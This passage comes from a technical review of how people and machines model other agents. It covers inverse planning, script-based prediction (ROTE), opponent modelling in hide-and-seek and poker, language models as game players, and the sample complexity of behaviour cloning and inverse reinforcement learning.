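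The model's predictions of how many steps people would watch correlated with the actual numbers at 0.90 to 0.95. Pooled over all four experiments, it scored 0.89 on a measure that also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Three simpler models scored no higher than 0.21. One of them inferred the character's goal but ignored the downside of watching longer, and it tended to watch for too long. Ying and colleagues set β and the other parameters in advance, so their experiments test inverse planning more strictly than the 2009 experiments did. The model also predicted when people would rather watch the novice than the expert. People preferred the novice when it had just questioned one of only a few wizards, because its next steps would show whether it had received the amulet.

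People watched somewhat more than the model did, often one or two extra steps in the 2025 game. Ying and colleagues suggest that people wanted to be sure the character's last move wasn't a mistake. The 2026 paper adds curiosity and a general preference for more evidence as possible reasons.

The averages of about three and seven steps measure how much evidence people thought was worth buying in a small maze, when they knew the character was an expert and it did take the best route. They were rewarded for finding an amulet and were never asked to predict the character's next move. People would presumably need to watch for longer if the character took strange routes.

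### Scripts instead of goals

People don't always look for a goal behind an action. In *When Other People Feel Like "Robots"*, Ullman and Bass give the example of a coffee-shop worker who asks whether you want milk. You probably don't wonder which beliefs and desires led to the question, because asking it is part of the job's script. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, they argue that research on theory of mind has largely neglected how people reason about such automatic behaviour.

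The two ways of seeing the worker lead to different predictions when something unusual happens. If you have just ordered your coffee black, a worker who asks to find out what you want won't ask, but one who asks out of habit might.

Jha and colleagues built the script account into a prediction program called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). ROTE treats the target agent as if it were running a short computer program and tries to infer which one.

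A language model reads a record of the situations the agent has faced and the actions it has taken, or a plain-English summary of that record. The model then writes many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour. One program might make the agent walk left until it hits a wall and then turn back, while another might make the agent walk to the nearest green block and pick it up.

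ROTE then checks each program against the agent's recorded actions. At every step, it gives a probability of 1 − ε to the action the program would have taken and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. To get the program's weight, it multiplies the probabilities of all the actions the agent took by the program's prior probability. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1, for example, a match contributes a factor of 0.9 and a mismatch a factor of 0.02. If two programs have the same prior, one that fits all 20 steps gets 45 times the weight of one that fits 19, and about 2,000 times the weight of one that fits 18. ROTE can also replace the least likely programs with new ones, which helped when it had few candidates.

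Finally, ROTE takes the programs with the most weight, runs them on the current situation, and counts each one's predicted action in proportion to its weight. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that picks up a toy. At first, the robot's actions fit both tidying toys into the bedroom and putting them on chairs in the living room. When the robot sets the toy on a chair, the weight shifts to the programs that bring toys to chairs.

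ROTE doesn't require the agent to be efficient, but it can also represent an agent that pursues a goal, because a program can include a search for the shortest path. Some of Jha and colleagues' own scripts include such a search.

### How ROTE compares with human observers

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on their ten scripts and on recordings of ten people acting out each script for 30 steps. They also asked 25 other people to watch the first 20 steps of such recordings and predict the next five actions. In a similar study, people predicted what the scripted agents would do.

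| Predictor | Scripted agents | People acting out scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |

These are each method's best accuracies when predicting several steps ahead. There are six possible actions, so random guessing would score about 17%. AutoToM, a program that does inverse planning with hypotheses from a language model, scored exactly zero with two of the three language models that Jha and colleagues tried. This suggests a more basic failure, so its poor results may not be evidence against the whole idea of inferring goals. The task also favoured ROTE, because the people in the recordings had been asked to follow scripts.

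ROTE also did well at predicting an agent run by a language model. In a household simulator with 19 possible actions, it predicted the agent's next action correctly 54% of the time, compared with 33% for the best language model asked to predict it directly.

Jha and colleagues conclude that ROTE predicts people's next actions as accurately as human observers do. For the scripted agents, they report that ROTE was not significantly less accurate than people, with p-values of 0.31 for the next action and 0.17 for several steps. A p-value of 0.17 means that if ROTE and people were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 17% of the time. These results therefore don't establish that ROTE is less accurate than people or that the two are equally accurate.

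Suppose people were 8 percentage points more accurate than ROTE in such a study, with a standard error of 6 points. The p-value would be 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a 4-point advantage for ROTE to a 20-point advantage for people. To show that the two are about equally accurate, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider negligible, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero. Jha and colleagues' study was probably too small for this, because ROTE's 52% alone had a standard error of 4.6 points.

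Performance also varied by task, which the averages don't show. People were still much better than ROTE at predicting someone who was patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was better with some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. Jha and colleagues think people tend to do better when the behaviour has a goal, but that doesn't explain people's advantage on the clockwise patrol.

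People also had more observations than ROTE. Before the 20 steps, they saw three other trajectories by the same agent so that they could learn how the grid worked and what agents might do there. ROTE was given only the 20 steps. Jha and colleagues consider this fair because language models were trained on a lot of code for grid worlds and the agents in them. The comparison may be fair, but it can't show how well people predict after 20 steps alone.

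### When each assumption saves observations

Assuming that an agent acts efficiently saves the most observations when the agent has a stable goal and the observer knows how much time or effort each action takes. Seeing one detour may then be enough to predict the agent's route through a place where nobody has watched it before. A script requires neither condition, so an observer who has seen one full lap of a patrol can predict the next lap without knowing what the patrol is for.

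Assuming that people act efficiently misleads an observer who misjudges the time or effort their options take. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes earlier research in which people weighed the time a shortcut would save against the mental effort of leaving a familiar route. An observer who ignores that effort may see a colleague walk home the long way and conclude that the colleague wants something along it. Seeing the same detour repeatedly strengthens this mistake. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, people became more confident of a hidden stop each time they saw the same unexplained bend in a path, and they would probably become more confident even if the bend were only a habit.

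Being with someone else also changes how burdensome an action is. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that when people act together, a model has to represent their relationship to explain what observers infer about their goals and how burdensome they find their actions. A person who takes the long way home with a friend may just want to talk, but an observer who ignores the friendship could infer that the person prefers that route. Observers could similarly misread a learned policy. There may be no reason a person would recognise for why the trained Lunar Lander pilot slid along the ground to the pad.

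Assuming that an agent follows a script leads to wrong predictions when the agent adapts to something new. Suppose an agent has carried several green blocks to a corner, always by the same route. One program that could explain this repeats a fixed series of moves, and another takes green blocks to the corner by the shortest available path. Both fit every step so far, so another hundred steps of the same kind would not change their relative weights. If someone then puts a wall across the route, the agent's next few steps will probably show which program fits.

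Mistakes can also help identify a program, because there are usually fewer ways to reach a particular wrong answer than the right one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), a language model receives a correct program for solving a visual puzzle and a wrong answer from a person or an AI model, then edits the program to produce that wrong answer. The edited program is a guess at the rule the solver followed, and an observer could use it to predict the solver's answers to similar puzzles. A single wrong answer may still fit several edits.

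An observer can use both goals and scripts to explain an agent's actions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) aims to let robots imitate a task after a few demonstrations. It represents each hypothesis as a program and scores it by how well a roughly rational planner following that program would reproduce the demonstration. One hypothesis can therefore combine a goal with a convention, such as always doing the steps in a certain order.

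## How do machines model an opponent while playing against it?

Unlike the agents in most of the earlier experiments, an opponent responds to the observer. The observer also has to choose moves while it is still learning, and those moves affect what it sees next. Hide-and-seek is about the smallest game in which all this happens. In each round, a hider and a seeker choose left or right at the same time. The seeker wins a point for finding the hider and loses a point for missing, and the hider's score is the reverse. Game theorists call this game matching pennies.

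If the hider goes left with probability q and the seeker searches left with probability s, the seeker's average score per round is

(2s − 1)(2q − 1).

If either player chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, the seeker averages zero points a round whatever the other player does. The game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to toss coins. The equilibrium strategy is safe, but in this game it gains nothing against a weak opponent. If the hider goes left 60% of the time, a seeker who always searches left gains an average of 0.2 points a round, while a seeker who tosses a coin still averages zero. The seeker needs a model of the hider to know which side to search.

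### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, the method from 1951, the seeker counts how often the hider has gone each way and searches the more common side. The seeker needs to know only which actions exist, and it assumes that q, the hider's probability of going left, stays fixed. If q is 0.9, the hider goes left in most of the first three rounds with probability 0.97. If q is 0.6, the seeker needs about 65 rounds for the probability of a left majority to reach 0.95. The seeker can choose the better side long before it knows q accurately, because any estimate above 0.5 leads it to search left.

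Counting fails badly if the hider alternates between left and right. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the seeker's forecast settles near 50% even though the next move is certain. The seeker also scores worse than it would by tossing a coin. If the hider starts on the left, left is one ahead after every odd round, so the seeker searches left next and the hider goes right. The seeker loses every even round and breaks even on average in the odd rounds, for an average loss of half a point a round.

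### Choosing from a library of opponent types

A seeker with a list of possible opponents can spot the alternating hider within a few rounds. The list might also include hiders who favour one side, and hiders who stay put after escaping but switch after being found (win-stay, lose-shift). The seeker updates the odds on each type after every move, as with the candidate policies earlier. Someone has to write or collect the list beforehand, and it must include a type close to the real opponent.

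*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012, originally 2005) tested this method in Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker in which two players each hold one private card and share one card on the table. For each 200-hand match, the program drew 1,000 complete strategies at random from its prior and weighted each by how well it fit the opponent's play. After fewer than 20 hands, one strategy held most of the weight. Against opponents drawn from the same prior, the program won more than a leading rival that relied on frequencies alone, though this is the most favourable test for a Bayesian program.

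Southey and colleagues report the figure of 20 hands while discussing matches against an equilibrium player, which their prior fitted poorly, so it does not mean that the program had an accurate model of its opponent by then. They add that a larger sample of strategies would weaken the effect.

The same false certainty can arise in hide-and-seek. Suppose the library contains only a hider who goes left 90% of the time and one who goes right 90% of the time, but the real hider chooses by tossing a fair coin. As before, each move shifts the odds between the two types by a factor of 9. After 100 rounds, the hider will typically have gone to one side about 8 more times than the other, which gives odds of about 43 million to 1 in favour of a wrong type. The seeker can detect the error by checking its forecasts, because the hider will go to the predicted side only half the time instead of 90%.

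Full-size Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁸ states, so a player will almost never see the same situation twice. Southey and colleagues therefore used a prior in which ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs, determine a whole strategy. After 200 hands, their program had won about as much as the frequency-based one. They suggest that 200 hands may be too few in a game this large, even with a prior written by an expert.

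### Learning the policy directly

A seeker can also work without a list by estimating the hider's probabilities separately for each situation. If a situation is defined by what both players did in the last round, there are four to track, which is enough to capture both alternation and win-stay, lose-shift. If the hider's rule depends on the last three rounds, there are 64, and the seeker has to see each one several times. This method needs far more data than using a list does, and it needs a default guess for situations that have not yet come up.

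Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, built a model of an overly aggressive Texas hold'em program. They recorded how often the program folded, called or raised in each situation, with both players' cards visible. Where they had no data, they assumed it would call. They computed strategies to beat the model and varied how much these strategies relied on it. When they had observed fewer than 100,000 games, strategies that relied more on the model won less from the real opponent and were easier to beat.

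The figures of 20 hands and 100,000 games differ because they measure different things. Southey and colleagues measured how long it took to settle on one of 1,000 ready-made strategies in a tiny game, while Johanson and Bowling measured how much data a model with no useful prior needed before it was profitable to rely on. Even Johanson and Bowling's simplified version of Texas hold'em had more than six billion states, and a perfect counter-strategy would have won only 0.028 bets per game from this opponent.

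### Conditioning play on an embedding

An embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network uses to summarise a history, like ToMnet's character summary. A second network uses the embedding and the current situation to choose moves. In hide-and-seek, one number might come to represent how often the hider goes left and another how often it switches, although nobody tells the network to use those features. Training requires a large and varied collection of other players.

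Li and colleagues' cooking program learns its embeddings by predicting a partner's next few actions. Training also keeps the embeddings close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the program can sample new ones to generate practice partners. With unfamiliar machine partners in four kitchens, it scored 431 points on average, against 195 for a program trained to play one policy with everyone. But in the kitchen with the strictest division of labour, it scored 28 and the simpler program 70. Li and colleagues suspect that being ready for uncooperative partners is a disadvantage where each cook only needs to stick to a role.

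A player unlike any in training still gets an embedding, and there may be no way to tell from its values that it is meaningless. The second network may also learn to ignore the history. Ni and colleagues argue that a single program trained with many partners tends to learn moves that work tolerably with all of them. They show this in a game where one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter, and the other guesses the number. Each trained pair develops its own code. As the number of training partners grew, a program with one policy for everyone fell behind a program that inferred which code its partner was using.

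Ni and colleagues found a similar advantage in Overcooked with ten partners their program had not trained with. The program keeps several specialist policies and picks one to suit the partner's apparent intentions. When it could see the whole kitchen, it matched or beat the single policy in six of seven layouts. It has to start each game with a randomly chosen specialist because it has no evidence about the partner yet. A rival program more often chose the action that the partner's own training partner would have chosen, but its average score was lower.

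### What playing adds to watching

A player can run experiments that a spectator can't. Suppose a seeker faces a hider who either always alternates sides or follows win-stay, lose-shift. If the seeker finds the hider every round, the hider switches sides every round under either strategy, so the seeker can't tell which one it is using. If the seeker deliberately misses once, an alternating hider switches again, while a win-stay, lose-shift hider stays put. The seeker then knows which strategy it faces, but it has lost a point that round instead of winning one.

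Johanson and Bowling found that a million games in which their opponent played against itself were useless for building a counter-strategy, because the opponent's strategy kept it out of some parts of the game. They got much better results from a million games against Probe, a program that never folds and calls or raises at random. Probe plays terribly, but it pushes the opponent into situations that reveal more of the opponent's policy.

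Choosing its own moves also helps a program separate cause from coincidence. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of negotiators who make concessions when they already expect a deal. A program that studies recordings of these negotiations may learn that deals follow concessions, but not whether concessions cause deals. A program that takes part can test this by making concessions at random in similar situations.

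Few studies test predictions of how a real person will respond to a chosen action. Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on modelling other agents. In only nine did the main evaluation measure a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of those also scored a forecast of the response. In one of the two, a study of educational games, a model's predictions improved while the policy chosen with it performed worse. Jiang and Wang's sample doesn't cover the whole field, and they found both studies only by searching for such cases.

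#### Hidden cards

A player's moves can also hide evidence. In poker, if either player folds, the opponent's cards usually stay hidden. When both players show their cards, the likelihood of a strategy is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gives to the opponent's actions with those cards. After a fold, the observer has to add up this product over every set of cards D that the opponent could have held:

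P(folded hand | strategy) ∝ Σ_D Π_i P(action i | D, play so far, strategy).

A folded hand gives some information about the opponent, but less than a hand whose cards are shown. An observer who counts only the shown hands will get a distorted picture of the opponent, because the hands that reach the end are not a random sample.

Suppose the seeker in hide-and-seek can stay at home, which scores zero and doesn't reveal the hider's choice. After a run of bad luck, the seeker may conclude that it will never find this hider, stop looking, and so never see the evidence that would correct the mistake. The frequency-based poker program that Southey and colleagues tested had the same problem. It could end up predicting that its opponent always held a winning hand, and once it started folding, it got no evidence to correct that prediction.

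### The risk of exploiting a wrong model

A seeker who believes that the hider goes left 90% of the time can gain an average of 0.8 points a round by always searching left. But if the belief is wrong, or the hider notices and moves right, the seeker can lose as much as a point a round. A hider could also go left a few times on purpose to mislead the seeker. The exploitability of a strategy is how much it would lose on average, relative to equilibrium play, to an opponent who knew it and responded perfectly. It is 1 for always searching left and 0 for tossing a coin. Searching left 60% of the time gains an average of 0.16 points a round if the belief is right and loses at most 0.2 on average if it is wrong.

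Johanson and Bowling describe an earlier method, the restricted Nash response, in which the player solves an altered game where the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play freely the rest of the time. In hide-and-seek, with the same 90% model, the solution changes abruptly at p = 5/9. Up to that point, the seeker keeps tossing a coin, because the hider can use its free moves to cancel out its bias. Beyond it, the seeker always searches left.

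Poker allows better compromises because a player can depart from equilibrium in some situations and not in others. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Leduc hold'em, where setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain with only 6% of the exploitability. Johanson and Bowling's own method relies more on the model in situations where more data is available.

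Li and Huang add a check that works even if the model is wrong. Their program uses its observations to propose a strategy, then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from that strategy. It plays the strategy only if that amount is within a preset limit, which was 0.15 chips per hand in their main test. A mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings, but the expected loss stays within the limit, though bad luck with the cards can still make actual losses larger. A perfect opponent could win 2.04 chips per hand from a simpler program that used the same model but switched between equilibrium play and an all-out attack on the modeled opponent's weaknesses.

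This kind of safety requires many observations. Li and Huang's program acts on a difference from equilibrium only when the difference is statistically clear and larger than 10 percentage points. By that standard, it would almost never act against a hider who goes left 60% of the time. Twelve of their 24 scripted poker opponents had small faults spread over many situations, and a stricter all-or-nothing rule exploited none of those twelve within the main test's 800 hands. Over all 24, Li and Huang's program eventually won 6.2 times as much per hand as that rule. In short matches of a larger game, their program, too, often lacked enough evidence to act. The check also requires a search through the whole game, which is feasible only in small games.

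### When the opponent is predicting too

So far the hider has followed a rule that the seeker could in principle discover. If the hider also predicts the seeker, each good prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games two perfectly rational players cannot both learn to predict each other.

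Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves, as in hide-and-seek. The theorem alters these games by adding a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. Each player learns only its own payoffs and sees only the opponent's past moves. It always chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its forecasts of the opponent's moves, giving later rounds less weight than earlier ones. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecasts and the actual probabilities of the opponent's moves shrinks to zero.

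In the simplest case, both players care only about the current round and forecast each other's moves well. If the hider were certain to go left, the seeker would expect this and search left. The hider would expect that and go right, which contradicts the seeker's forecast. At least one player must therefore be randomising, and a rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff.

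Suppose the seeker values a find on the left at 1 point, a find on the right at 1.1 and a miss at −1. Its two options are equally good only if it forecasts that the hider will go left with probability 2.1/4.1, or about 0.512. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the seeker could have reached only finitely many forecasts. But its payoffs came from a continuous range, so the probability that one of those forecasts is the required number is zero. The same applies to the hider, so neither player randomises, which means at least one of them is forecasting badly.

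Foster and Young extend the proof to players who plan ahead. If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, whatever learning method the players use.

A good deal of prediction is still possible. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", but the abstract doesn't give the size of that fraction. A spectator can also predict averages that hardly help the players. If both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium, even though neither player learns to predict the other's next move. And if each player knows the other's payoffs, they can work out the equilibrium and use it as their forecast.

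Players can also learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Foster and Young credit this result to Kalai and Lehrer, but point out that the condition is hard to meet. If the hider and seeker each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, each will respond with definite moves rather than random ones, so neither will behave as the other expects.

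The theorem also doesn't apply to an opponent with a fixed policy, or to a noisily rational one, as in Baker and colleagues' model. A noisy player randomises even when one move is slightly better, so the step that relies on exactly equal payoffs fails. Most people and many programs are noisy in this way. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect trouble when two skilled players model each other, but it doesn't limit how well a program can predict an ordinary person.

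### Language models as players

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models on hide-and-seek. Some opponents were programs that followed simple rules, and others learned from play at different levels of sophistication. A level-0 opponent learns how often the other player goes each way, and opponents at levels 1 and 2 model players who are themselves learning. The researchers could see each opponent's beliefs and move probabilities at every round, so they could measure a forecast's squared error against the true probability, without the extra error from the opponent's randomness.

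In live play, each pair played 20 matches of 50 rounds. After training on winning moves, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved its average score against the level-2 opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, which also learned to name the opponent's strategy and predict its move, improved in both roles too. But on recorded games, this version's forecasts had a squared error of 0.131, while always forecasting 50% would have had an error of 0.052. A model can play better without forecasting well because its move depends only on whether its forecast is above or below 50%.

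Xie and colleagues then trained the small model to forecast the opponent's probabilities directly, and tested it on ten-round recordings. The table also includes GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Each of the three pairs of rows comes from a different set of matches, so comparisons within a pair are the most reliable.

| Forecaster | Information in addition to the moves so far | Squared error |
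|---|---|---|
| Trained small model | Opponent's type and settings | 0.012 |
| Trained small model | None | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.064 |
| Predictor trained on these kinds of opponent | None | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own estimate of the opponent's belief | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 | The opponent's true belief | 0.015 |

An error of 0.012 corresponds to a typical miss of 11 percentage points, and 0.052 to one of 23 points. Always predicting 50% had an error of 0.059 on an earlier set of similar matches, so the small model was barely better than that without the opponent's type. This was partly because it had always received the type during training. When Xie and colleagues trained it further with the type left out of half the examples, its error without the type was 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the type always included. Its predictions improved against levels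 1 and 2 but got worse against level 0.

GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. When the prompt included the opponent's true belief about what GPT-5.4's side would do next, the model chose the better move in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36 when it used its own estimate of that belief. Asking the model to state the opponent's belief before forecasting did not clearly help, and the stated beliefs were less accurate than always saying 50%.

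Ten rounds seem to contain enough information for a fairly good forecast, since the specially trained predictor had an error of only 0.019 on the same histories. Unlike GPT-5.4, that predictor had already learned from many matches with these kinds of opponents. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model when the study appeared in October 2026, so newer models may be better at working out an opponent's type.

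In 12 longer matches, knowing the type helped most early on. Over the first ten rounds, the reported averages imply an error of roughly 0.01 for the small model given the type and 0.08 for simple counting. Over the next twenty rounds, the errors were 0.028 and 0.034, so counting was nearly as accurate.

#### Poker agents that take notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play Texas hold'em against one another in 100-hand sessions. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. They usually labelled another player, for example as "aggressive", within the first seven hands, and by hand 15 they were writing predictions of what that player would do in particular situations. Lin and Hou take this as evidence of behaviour resembling theory of mind.

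The labels were much less impressive as predictions. Lin and Hou checked 56 of them against how the players had actually behaved, and 31 (55.4%) had the right direction, compared with the 28 expected from coin tosses. With so few labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 68%. The agents did tend to give stronger labels to players who differed more from the table's average, so they could partly identify who was unusual. The test was also hard, because all the players were copies of one model and may have differed very little.

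The agents nevertheless seem to have acted on their notes. After an agent first labelled an opponent, its play shifted about twice as much as the play of agents without notes did at arbitrary points in a session, although one of the statistical tests found no significant effect. Agents without notes also had instructions not to write any, so the experiment can't separate the effect of remembering from that of stopping to reflect. If the labels are little better than chance, an agent that changes its strategy after seven hands takes the risk that Li and Huang's check was designed to limit.

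## How many demonstrations do imitation and inverse reinforcement learning need?

Research on imitation starts with a target agent that demonstrates a task and an observer that learns from the recordings. This is easier than modeling a poker opponent, who may be trying to mislead the observer. The field has the most developed theory of sample complexity, the number of observations an observer needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Its papers call the target agent the "expert", even if it performs badly.

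The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the observer wants to learn. Suppose a Lunar Lander pilot has two equally good routes to the pad and takes the left one 70% of the time. To copy the pilot's behaviour, an observer has to learn how often the pilot takes each route. To match the pilot's score, the observer can take either route every time. To recover the reward functions that could explain the flights, the observer needs to know that the pilot uses both routes and where the routes the pilot never takes would have led.

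### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The observer picks the candidate policy that best predicts the recorded actions from the recorded situations. If the observer is a neural network, each setting of its weights is a candidate policy.

The traditional worry about cloning is that errors compound. The recordings contain only situations the pilot got into, so a copy that makes one mistake may enter a spin it has no examples of and then make more mistakes. Suppose a flight lasts 1,000 steps, each step flown correctly earns a point, and the copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step. It loses an average of 0.1 points per flight if it recovers immediately from every mistake, and about 48 if it never recovers. When errors are this rare, doubling the length of the flight without recovery roughly quadruples the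 loss, because the copy has twice as many chances to go wrong and, on average, twice as many points left to lose when it does.

Errors compound when an observer runs a copy of the pilot in a simulator to see how a flight will end, but not when the observer only predicts the next action in a real flight, because the real pilot stays at the controls.

The traditional analysis bounds the copy's average loss of score, up to a constant factor, by

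R H log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded flights, H is the number of steps in each, R is the largest possible total score, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the number of flights needed grows with H². This growth motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the copy flies and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches.

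Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning from recordings can often avoid the extra factor of H. They train the copy with a penalty of −log p for each action the pilot took, as in ToMnet's training, and analyse whole flights instead of single steps. The copy and the pilot pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement in a flight is the same whichever of them is flying. Recordings of the pilot therefore show how often the copy would leave the pilot's path on its own. A flight with a disagreement loses at most R, however long it is.

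For a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost score ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps, H, no longer appears explicitly, but R and log |Π| can still depend on it. If every step earns points, R grows with H, and the number of flights needed grows in proportion to H instead of H². If the copy can learn a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H as well.

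The proof also assumes that the expert's exact policy is among the candidates. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a small fraction e of steps, a version of cloning that counts mismatches can lose about RHe, no matter how many flights it is trained on. The old worry is therefore still reasonable for an observer whose candidates only approximate the target, as they probably would for a person.

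Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to meet this assumption by giving each copy the same network architecture as the learned policy it imitated. They varied the length of the recordings from 50 to 500 steps. In a simulated walking task, length had little effect on how far the copy scored below the original policy, and in an Atari game longer recordings narrowed the gap slightly. When the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer.

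### An example with a million candidates

Suppose a landing scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, and the observer has a million candidate policies and wants 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 1,000,000/0.05 is about 16.8. Ignoring constants, the observer needs 16.8/0.1, or about 170 flights, to come within 0.1 of a deterministic pilot's average score. Including the theorem's constants raises this to about 1,400 flights.

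As before, the number of candidates matters little, and a billion candidates would raise the number of flights needed from 170 to only about 240. But a neural network's weights can be set in vastly more than a billion ways. The network in the walking task had roughly 5,700 weights, and at 32 bits each, the same calculation gives 1.3 million recordings, while Foster and colleagues used hundreds. Counting every setting of the weights greatly overstates the difficulty because many settings give almost the same policy.

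Rare situations are one reason the error can't generally shrink faster than 1/n. If an engine fails in one flight out of 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded flights include no failure at all, and the observer then has no direct evidence of how the pilot handles one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the probability of missing any of the S situations that the expert visits by

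S (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. With 100 situations and p = 0.01, about 760 trajectories are enough to see all of them with 95% confidence.

Interactive methods, which can question the expert, don't remove this limit in general. Foster and colleagues construct an environment with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies. When each step can earn a point, every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times H/n in this environment.

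### Deterministic and noisy targets

If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the bound gains a term that shrinks more slowly. Leaving out constants and a factor of log n, it becomes

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(|Π|/δ) / n.

σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the score it can expect, and it is never larger than R². In the worst case, halving the error takes four times as many flights.

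| Policy of the target agent | Flights for an error of 0.1 | Flights for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 170 | 1,700 |
| Noisy, worst case | 1,700 | 170,000 |

These figures again assume a million candidates and 95% confidence, and they ignore constants.

To see where the slower rate comes from, suppose a pilot chooses at random between an approach that always lands and one that always crashes. The observer doesn't see the scores, so it can't tell which approach is better. To match the pilot's landing rate to within 10 percentage points, it has to estimate, with about the same accuracy, how often the pilot uses each approach. As in an opinion poll, the number of observations needed is proportional to one over the squared error.

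Randomness between equally good options doesn't have this effect. A pilot who varies between two safe routes has σ² = 0, so the slow term disappears. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes Foster and colleagues' result as showing that the 1/√n rate is unavoidable if the noisy expert may be suboptimal. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists lower bounds with the same contrast, one over the error for deterministic experts and one over the squared error for noisy ones.

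The choice of measure can hide this difference. In the earlier landing-rate example, the extra squared error shrinks as 1/n, but the typical gap between the estimate and the true rate shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that a squared measure of the distance between the copy's trajectories and the expert's shrinks as 1/n whether the expert is deterministic or noisy.

People are nearly always noisy, so an observer trying to match a person's performance should expect the slower rate to the extent that the noise affects the result. A learned policy can be noisy or deterministic. Many trained networks produce a probability for each action, and the user can run the network by always taking the most probable action or by drawing one at random. Foster and colleagues made their walking and Atari experts deterministic by always taking the most probable action. Imitating the same network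 could therefore require about 170 flights or up to about 1,700, depending on how its actions are chosen.

If an observer knows the architecture of a learned policy, it can use a set of candidate policies that is certain to include the target. Nobody has such a set for a person. The bounds also assume that the policy stays fixed, but a person's policy will change while they are still learning the task.

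### Looking for the skill behind the noise

Sometimes the observer wants to know what an agent would do without its mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some noise. They prove that in the worst case, the number of recordings needed to recover the good policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, roughly as

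(1 − η)⁻ᴴ.

This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the noise is like. For a pilot who acts at random 30% of the time, ten more decisions multiply the number of demonstrations needed by 35, and fifty more multiply it by about 56 million. Intuitively, this is because some situations arise only after a long run of good decisions, which a noisy pilot almost never completes.

Being able to question the noisy expert helps a great deal. The copy flies, and the observer asks the expert for an action in each situation the copy reaches. A bad answer doesn't send the flight off course, because the copy is flying, and the observer can identify the good policy from many answers. The amount of data needed then grows at most with the square of the task's length. It doesn't depend on the length at all if the good policy is deterministic and the noise is not too strong or too concentrated on one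 action.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small language models that add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each step, and everything after its first error was random. Cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. A standard interactive method also learned nothing, while their own method reached perfect accuracy. During training, their method makes the copy always take its most probable action, so the copy's own randomness doesn't cause errors either. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

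The exponential growth doesn't apply to an observer who wants to predict the noisy pilot, mistakes included. The mistakes are then part of the policy, so Foster and colleagues' results for noisy experts apply.

### Recovering the rewards behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. More than one always fits, and more observations of the same behaviour cannot always narrow the choice. Some researchers therefore estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

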